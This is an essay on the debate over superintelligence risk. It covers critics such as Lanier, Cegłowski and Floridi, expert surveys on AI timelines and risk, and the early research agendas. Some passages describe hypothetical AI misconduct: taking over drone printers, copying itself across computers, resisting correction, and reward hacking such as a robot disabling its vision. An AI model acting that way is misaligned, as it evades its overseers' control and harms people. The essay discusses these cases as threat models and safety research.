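Lanier also replied directly to people who expected superintelligence soon. Nobody knew how the brain represents most kinds of thought, he said, so nobody knew how much more progress was needed. Without knowing that, people couldn't conclude from accelerating progress that superintelligence was near. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is far off.

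### The killer drones

Lanier addressed the danger itself by imagining that someone had worked out how to print cheap little drones that could kill people. Teenagers or terrorists might make so many that nobody could find them all, or an AI program might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier asked whether it made any difference which happened. He thought the problem was the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, and that society would have to find a way to control such devices in either case. In his view, people in technology preferred fantasies about AI because controlling the devices was such an uncomfortable political problem.

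MIRI answered that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas makes the same point, since gorillas are much stronger than the humans their fate depends on.

Lanier is right that drones already in the air are equally deadly whoever sent them. Afterwards, though, the police can arrest teenagers and seize their printers, whereas a program that planned better than the police might copy itself to other computers, design a different weapon or pay someone to build one. Intelligence therefore affects which devices an attacker can get. But MIRI's comparison leaves out how much people depend on their hands, tools and each other, so controlling dangerous devices would still be useful against an intelligent machine.

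Cegłowski made a similar objection in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb on October 29, 2016. He said that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not persuade a cat to get into its carrier, and that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of emus that were damaging farms. He also said that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island, because their ability depends on a whole civilization.

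The island is the best of these examples, and it supports Hanson's view that no single project could outpace everyone else. The animal examples are less convincing, because an intelligent opponent can lose at first and still win. Cat owners manage their cats with food and a closed door, and Australians later killed tens of thousands of emus by paying hunters a bounty.

### The comparison with religion

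Lanier also thought the myth was a religion in technical language. He said that programmers who had rejected traditional belief were recreating it, with an end of days and a supreme being that people should be terrified of.

Science-fiction writers had been making this comparison for years. Cory Doctorow's *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007) contrasted two views of history. In one, the world has been getting worse since a lost paradise and must end in disaster. In the other, it keeps improving until it reaches the singularity, when no further improvement is possible. Doctorow quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for the singularity, "the rapture of the nerds", and in 2012 he and Charles Stross used it as the title of a novel.

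In an online question-and-answer session with readers of the novel (Doctorow and Stross 2012), Doctorow said the singularity was best understood as a metaphor for anxiety about how fast technology was changing, and wasn't useful as a literal prediction. He was not talking about Bostrom's fear. In 2007 he had described people copying their minds into computers and ceasing to be human "in rapture and joy", which is closer to Kurzweil's hopes.

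In a reply posted under the 2007 essay, the Australian writer Damien Broderick said that Vinge had noticed the resemblance to religion in 1986 and called it a coincidence of dates. Broderick wrote that the idea came from an exponential curve and that nobody expected Jesus to appear.

Floridi, who taught at Oxford, mocked both sides as two churches in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). The "Singularitarians" believed that superintelligence was likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that the present generation had to prevent this. The "AItheists", among whom he counted Searle, believed that computers could never think, so there was nothing to discuss. Floridi thought that ordinary machines, "no cleverer than a toaster", were already changing people's lives by doing more and more tasks better than people.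 He considered the real problem to be "Humanity At Large", the "H.A.L." of his title.

Floridi conceded that superintelligence was logically possible and that people would be in deep trouble if it appeared. But he said they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. The comparison makes sense only if the two are about equally unlikely. Much like Chomsky, he thought superintelligence was that unlikely because nobody knew how to begin building it or understood human intelligence well enough to copy it.

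Floridi repeated the argument in the Financial Times in January 2016, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. A reply in The Next Web (2016) correctly said that something that hasn't happened yet can still happen, but then appealed to Moore's law. Floridi had already answered that appeal with a joke from The Economist, which said that the average turkey had grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30, so on present trends turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years.

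Cegłowski explained most fully why the resemblance to religion might matter. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO is coming and argue for it so well that nobody can refute them. A sensible person still wouldn't join, because everything else about the visitors suggests a cult. He called this the outside view, and he thought AI risk looked bad from it because believers imagined building a god, said the fate of the world was at stake, and needed money. He also counted four ways superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk ten years later.

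The outside view is reasonable for someone who can't judge the arguments, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a person gives a warning a 10% chance of being true, and false warnings have these religious features three times as often as true ones. Noticing the features should lower the estimate to about 4%, which is still far too high to ignore if the warning is about extinction. The true ratio may be lower than three, since warnings about nuclear war and climate change also involve a possible catastrophe, an urgent duty and requests for money. Refining the estimate further requires looking at the arguments.

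Cegłowski did look at them. He doubted that a very intelligent machine would have a goal as simple as making paperclips, because complex minds probably have complex motives. But he also said that programmers who can't build a secure webcam would never manage to give a self-improving machine the right values, which is a reason to be more afraid of building one.

### Does the fear distract people from present harms?

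The belief could distract people from other problems whether or not it resembles a religion. Floridi said it did, calling it "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation" that made people forget famine, poverty and terrorism. Cegłowski compared the worriers to atomic scientists so absorbed in whether a test would set the atmosphere on fire that they forgot they were building a bomb. But the real scientists did the calculation, found a margin of safety and went on building the bomb.

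Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third were all American, and half of those in the second were British.

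Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so they differed in content but not tone. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much higher or lower than the control group's the ratings were among people who read about existential threats.

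| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, both results in the first row and the first experiment's result in the second row remained statistically significant. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

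This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas a government with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose among dangers. Floridi and Cegłowski were worried about how people with money and talent used them.

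Some advocates did want to move talent away from other problems. In MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion, Muehlhauser wrote that far fewer of the most talented people should work on climate change, and far more on AI safety. Cegłowski saw that such reasoning could lead people to put AI ahead of malaria, war and everything else, because if trillions of future lives depend on it, even a tiny chance of saving them matters more. But by Muehlhauser's count, only a handful of people were working on AI safety in 2014, so the field can't have drawn much talent from other problems.

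The evidence about governments is more recent and less direct. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign that politicians had neglected present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Funding for organizations that work on AI ethics had continued. These are selected examples, not a count of laws or money, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues also accept that some distraction is possible, since a measure that reduces bias may not reduce the risk of extinction.

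Other researchers think governments do overlook some harms. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review accepts the experiments on individuals but treats the question as unsettled for funding and regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* renews Floridi's complaint about rich countries, arguing that misinformation already does more harm in places such as Kenya. But it also objects to setting future catastrophes against immediate harms, arguing that neither side of that debate pays enough attention to poorer countries.

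## What AI researchers as a group believed

Both people who feared superintelligence and people who dismissed the fear said that AI researchers agreed with them. Several surveys between 2012 and 2017 tested this. The typical respondent expected human-level AI within several decades and thought it would probably be good for humanity, but saw a small chance of disaster. Answers varied a lot with who responded and how the question was worded.

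### The lists of May 2015

In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. He then quoted four AI researchers who were not worried: Oren Etzioni, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University.

Littman worried about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations, but he thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on people. Ng said that most people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to sentience or consciousness. Naam said that nobody would want a self-driving car that might ask for a raise. These are mostly objections to the idea of machines becoming conscious, and Russell had already said that consciousness was not the concern.

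Scott Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex that such articles always quoted the same few people, and he published a list of his own. It had ten living researchers, all prominent professors or industry scientists, along with Turing and Good. The living researchers included Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

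The list included only researchers who had made strong statements about a singularity in the near future, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both, so it mixed people who thought superintelligence was near with people who thought it was dangerous. Hans Moravec, for example, expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed the prospect.

Neither list shows how common either view was, since anyone can find four or ten people in a field of thousands. One of Alexander's readers also suggested that people optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust.

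Alexander thought there was little controversy. He wrote that the skeptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere in sight and that banning AI research would be idiotic. The leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. The best-known skeptics thought the risk deserved some attention. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that the two camps disagreed mainly about when to start preparing.

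This is a fair account of LeCun's and Horvitz's views in 2015, but it doesn't fit Searle or Pinker, who denied that there was a danger to prepare for. Alexander also admitted that researchers seriously disagreed about whether a sudden takeoff might leave no time to prepare.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already tried to measure opinion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about human-level AI, in the usual sense of a machine that can do most human jobs. They asked in what year the chance that such a machine existed would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They wrote to four groups:

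- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims;
- people who had attended two 2012 conferences on AGI, who were mostly technical researchers and wanted the field to pursue general intelligence directly;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

In the table, the years and the chance of superintelligence are medians. The chance of a bad outcome is an average, and it combines the answers "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

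| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
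| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The survey's most quoted result was that experts saw a nearly one-in-three chance of a bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from the two most pessimistic groups, both made up of people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. The most-cited authors put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, and thought an outcome that was good on balance was most likely, at 40%.

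The AGI enthusiasts had less effect on the dates. The most-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance was only ten years later than the whole sample's, and their median date for a 90% chance was slightly earlier. But Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who answered "never", as 16.5% of respondents did for the 90% question. Counting those answers as very late dates would make the median later.

People who think the whole subject is confused may also be less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and said that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied, to see whether their views differed, but only three answered. Their dates gave no sign that the missing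 researchers expected human-level AI later, though three answers are too few to be sure.

Earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected show how much the results can depend on who is polled. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The questions also differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

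The worry dated back to at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI, the scientific society that Horvitz had once led, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. Fellows are researchers whom the society honors for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, there was one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

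| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quoted some of the fellows' comments, including "Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016) reported in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if the form had offered it.

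### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine. They objected mainly that he had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. When Bostrom asked this, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Etzioni could conclude "no threat" from "more than 25 years" only by assuming that nobody needs to worry about anything further away than that. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", so his answer was used as evidence that he saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

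They were right that the survey is not evidence about danger. But their alternative headline also goes too far, because respondents had no way to express doubt. A fellow who thought superintelligence was only 60% likely still had to choose between a date and "never". Their own evidence about danger was also weak, because "more than half" of 29 people could be as few as 15, and an outcome that is bad on balance need not be an existential catastrophe.

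The two surveys' results on timing were largely consistent. The typical respondent among the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, with superintelligence some time after that. That respondent would have chosen "more than 25 years" in the 2016 survey. Bostrom probably would have too, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

Non-response is a problem for both surveys. In Etzioni's, 113 fellows did not answer. The true share of fellows who thought superintelligence would never come could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those 113 thought so, to 69%, if all of them did. The 25% he reported is a good estimate only if the fellows who did not answer thought much like those who did.

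Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016, and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should assess the risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said his article had offered "unique data on this topic", but he didn't explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger.

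In interviews that year, he was less dismissive than his headline. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said it was "absolutely" possible that AI would doom the human race over a thousand years or more, but that this shouldn't distract people from jobs and weapons. He told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of fifty or a hundred years. Bostrom could have agreed with that, which supports Alexander's view that the camps disagreed less than they seemed to.

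Etzioni also told Scientific American that he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", which means human-level AI. But he had asked about superintelligence, which is harder to build, so his figures make human-level AI look further away than the fellows may have thought it was.

### What researchers thought of Russell's argument

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did ask about danger in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to every author they could contact from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015. Of those 1,634 people, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016.

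Most people still didn't answer, but the team did more than Bostrom or Etzioni to guard against bias. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so people with strong views about superintelligence had no special reason to open it. The team also looked up a random sample of those who had not replied. They had been in the field for an average of 11.1 years, compared with 8.6 for those who replied, and had more citations. But among those who replied, neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon they expected human-level AI.

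Some respondents read the core of Russell's argument from Edge and then answered questions about it. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the passage, which ends by comparing the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
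|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and 63% thought that working on it in 2016 was less valuable than working on other problems. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace took the answers as broad support for the case for AI safety. Alexander worried on Slate Star Codex about a discrepancy in the results, but the two answers are compatible, because a person can accept that the danger is real and still think, as Ng did, that researchers should wait until they know more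 about the machines.

Respondents read Russell's argument without any reply from a skeptic, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and 48% wanted it prioritized more than it was, while 12% wanted it prioritized less. But their definition of safety research included making machine-learning programs easier to understand, which a researcher might support without any concern about superintelligence.

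The researchers doubted that progress would be explosive. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half of those who answered thought it was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level.

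Researchers gave median probabilities of 20% that the overall effect of human-level AI would be "extremely good", 25% "on balance good", 10% "on balance bad" and 5% "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the last. These answers were more hopeful than those of Bostrom's sample, but 5% is a high chance for researchers to give that their own field will cause something comparable to extinction.

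The team also asked what people most often misunderstood when they worried about AI, and AI Impacts sorted the 74 respondents' answers into categories. The largest specific category, with 13 people, was underestimating how far away general AI was. Only four made a complaint like Etzioni's, that people wrongly equated intelligence with something else, such as autonomy. In this small group, respondents gave the distance to general AI as a reason for skepticism much more often than any argument about motives.

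### How wording changed the dates

Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition than Bostrom's, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Averaged across respondents, the forecasts reached a 50% chance of this after 45 years, in 2061. But other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their forecasts reached 50% only after 122 years.

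This makes no sense if both groups understood the questions the same way. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the ability to do every occupation can't come later. The answers may differ because the second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which could make the difficulties more vivid.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Respondents gave a median of 40 years when asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, but a median chance of 30% when asked how likely the event was within 40 years. Grace and colleagues didn't know which wording produced better forecasts, so they averaged the results from both.

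Forecasts also varied by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Most of the famous participants in the public debate worked in North America or Britain, so its followers might not have known about this difference.

In early 2017, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh returned to Bostrom's original definition. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), he surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes academics' articles for the public.

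| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh noted that the forecasts of Bostrom's respondents as a whole were closer to these readers' than to the experts', and suspected that the AGI researchers were the reason. The readers may not have been typical of the public, because they reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The experts' 90% dates are also rough, since the form offered no specific year after 2100. Still, the results support the skeptics' complaint that people outside the field expected human-level AI too soon, at least by the standards of researchers at the time.

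### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

A survey can show what researchers believe without showing that they are right. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gave reasons to expect researchers' forecasts of AI to be poor. Experts in any field do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as weather forecasting. Researchers predicting human-level AI had no such practice, because nobody had built one.

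They also distinguished work that needs only effort from work that needs a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long it takes to finish a video game, but not how long it will take to prove a famous conjecture, and mathematicians seldom try. If human-level AI needed new ideas, researchers were in a worse position than mathematicians, because they didn't know what those ideas would be about.

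Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would arrive. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. They found more support for another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, since about a third of the experts' predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

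Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Brooks relied on it when he wrote that people only guess. The finding was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala have agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of an argument or a model, so Brooks, Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

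Armstrong sorted the predictions again and found that AI researchers placed 27% of theirs between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for AGI researchers and 47% for futurists. Ordinary AI researchers were therefore more cautious than the people who made the boldest claims. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, and the reasons for doubting their forecasts don't depend on his data.

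In his 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser pointed to a study of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trends tended to beat expert opinion. He saw no easy way to use models or trends to predict human-level AI, because trends in hardware don't show when someone will find the right algorithm. He concluded that people should distrust confident claims that human-level AI was either near or far away.

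### Surveys since 2016

Grace's group has repeated its survey three times. The newest results, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When asked about occupations, respondents still gave a much later date, 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap.

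The later surveys also asked directly for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio reported a median of 10% and an average of 18.3% for 2024.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the share was already between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

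These surveys are much larger than the early ones but have the same weaknesses. In 2024 only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. The survey team thought it had probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Self-selection can greatly distort the answers to such a question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked nearly the same thing before the event began, gave an average of 50.5%.

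Experts still disagree widely about what AI will do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

The most recent poll is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 12.7% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, compared with 67.5% of the fellows who answered Etzioni. The two groups are not directly comparable, but the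 difference is very large for polls taken ten years apart.

The researchers in that poll disagreed about how dangerous AI could be. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

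## What the skepticism changed in research and policy

Many skeptics wanted researchers and governments to put nearer problems ahead of superintelligence. By the end of 2016, much of AI safety research and American policy did so, but this doesn't prove the skeptics caused the change. In the same few years, deep learning improved quickly, Bostrom published his book, and Musk gave millions of dollars to safety research. The best evidence of the skeptics' influence is in the few documents that cite them or adopt their conclusions.

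### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In early January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, organized the conference with the Cambridge centre, and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. To encourage candor, the organizers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing what others had said without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he had wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start right away.

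On January 11 the institute published an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more people signed later. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long and doesn't contain the words "superintelligence", "singularity" or "extinction". The table compares its language with earlier statements.

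| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording of the 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | An "intelligence explosion" (Good, 1965) | AI research "is progressing steadily" |
| What could go wrong | Full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (Hawking, 2014) | "potential pitfalls" |
| What researchers should build | A "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (the Singularity Institute, until 2007) | Systems that are "robust and beneficial" and "do what we want them to do" |

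The letter also named the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 as an earlier project with similar motives. That panel had doubted an intelligence explosion would happen but had still recommended safety research, so the organizers were presenting their proposal as continuing something mainstream researchers had already endorsed.

LeCun, Etzioni and Norvig signed the open letter, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The institute's list of prominent signers begins with Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz; Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), opened with "Top AI researchers" rather than the famous names that had led the headlines a month earlier. AI Magazine printed the letter under ten names, all of them AI researchers or founders of AI companies (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015).

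Signing didn't commit anyone to much. A person who thought superintelligence impossible could still agree that research on reliable AI was important and timely. The signatures therefore show that people who disagreed about superintelligence could support the same research, but not how many researchers feared superintelligence.

It is harder to show that the organizers chose this wording to satisfy skeptics. They clearly wanted researchers on their side, and Tegmark wrote that the institute was "engaging many of the world's leading AI researchers" (Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*). But Russell already held the views in the letter. In the November 2014 Edge comment that the Future of Humanity Institute republished, he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned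 with human values". He added that people would have to solve this problem even for fairly unintelligent machines if they worked among humans.

Journalists reported the letter as a warning despite its careful wording. Gizmodo did so, and named Bill Gates among the signers, although he isn't on the institute's list of prominent signers. Some news stories had presented Horvitz as Gates's opponent, but Horvitz said on the radio program *Science Friday* that April that the two had talked at length and agreed that the issue needed attention. He blamed the press for the apparent split, according to *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015).

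### The research priorities and Musk's grants

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote a longer document on research priorities to go with the letter. In its section on long-term research, they discussed superintelligence, the subject of Dewey's fellowship at Oxford, and quoted the AAAI panel's skepticism together with its call for more research.

Most of the document concerned problems that also arise with ordinary software. It divided the work of making AI reliable into four areas:

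- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. For example, engineers might prove that a self-driving car's program never commands the brakes and the accelerator at once.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted. A car might obey every traffic law and still make its passengers sick.
- Security means protecting the system from attackers.
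- Control means letting people correct or stop the system after it has started running.

A researcher could work on any of these problems without having an opinion about the singularity, but each also applies to Bostrom's worry. His paperclip machine meets its specification perfectly, so it is a failure of validity, and if it resists correction, it is also a failure of control.

On January 15 Musk gave $10 million to fund the research the letter called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute administered the money and announced the first 37 grants in July. Tegmark said then that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues, not that it would happen. Musk, who paid for most of the program, had used more frightening language than almost anyone. The money therefore came from alarm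 about superintelligence, but many researchers could apply for it because the problem was described in more ordinary terms.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They included Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior caused by poor design.

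"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains some of the clearest evidence that skeptics influenced the field. Its introduction notes that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective. It argues that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that raising them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. It cites critics who had made this point.

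They then described five problems, using a house-cleaning robot as their example. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, quoted the list at length that October in its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The table's last column gives the superintelligence argument that each problem most resembles.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Similar argument about superintelligence |
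|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can then clean faster | Machines push anything left out of their objective to extremes (Russell) |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if it earns rewards for seeing no mess | A machine told to keep people "safe and happy" drugs them (Armstrong) |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it can't ask its owner about every object | People can't specify everything they value (Bostrom) |
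| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens | Nobody may be able to undo the first mistake |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Clean an office in a way that is safe only in a factory | Good behavior while a machine is weak says little about its behavior later (Bostrom) |

Researchers can test possible solutions on small programs. For side effects, the paper considered subtracting a penalty for changing the robot's surroundings:

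score = reward for cleaning − λ × amount of change,

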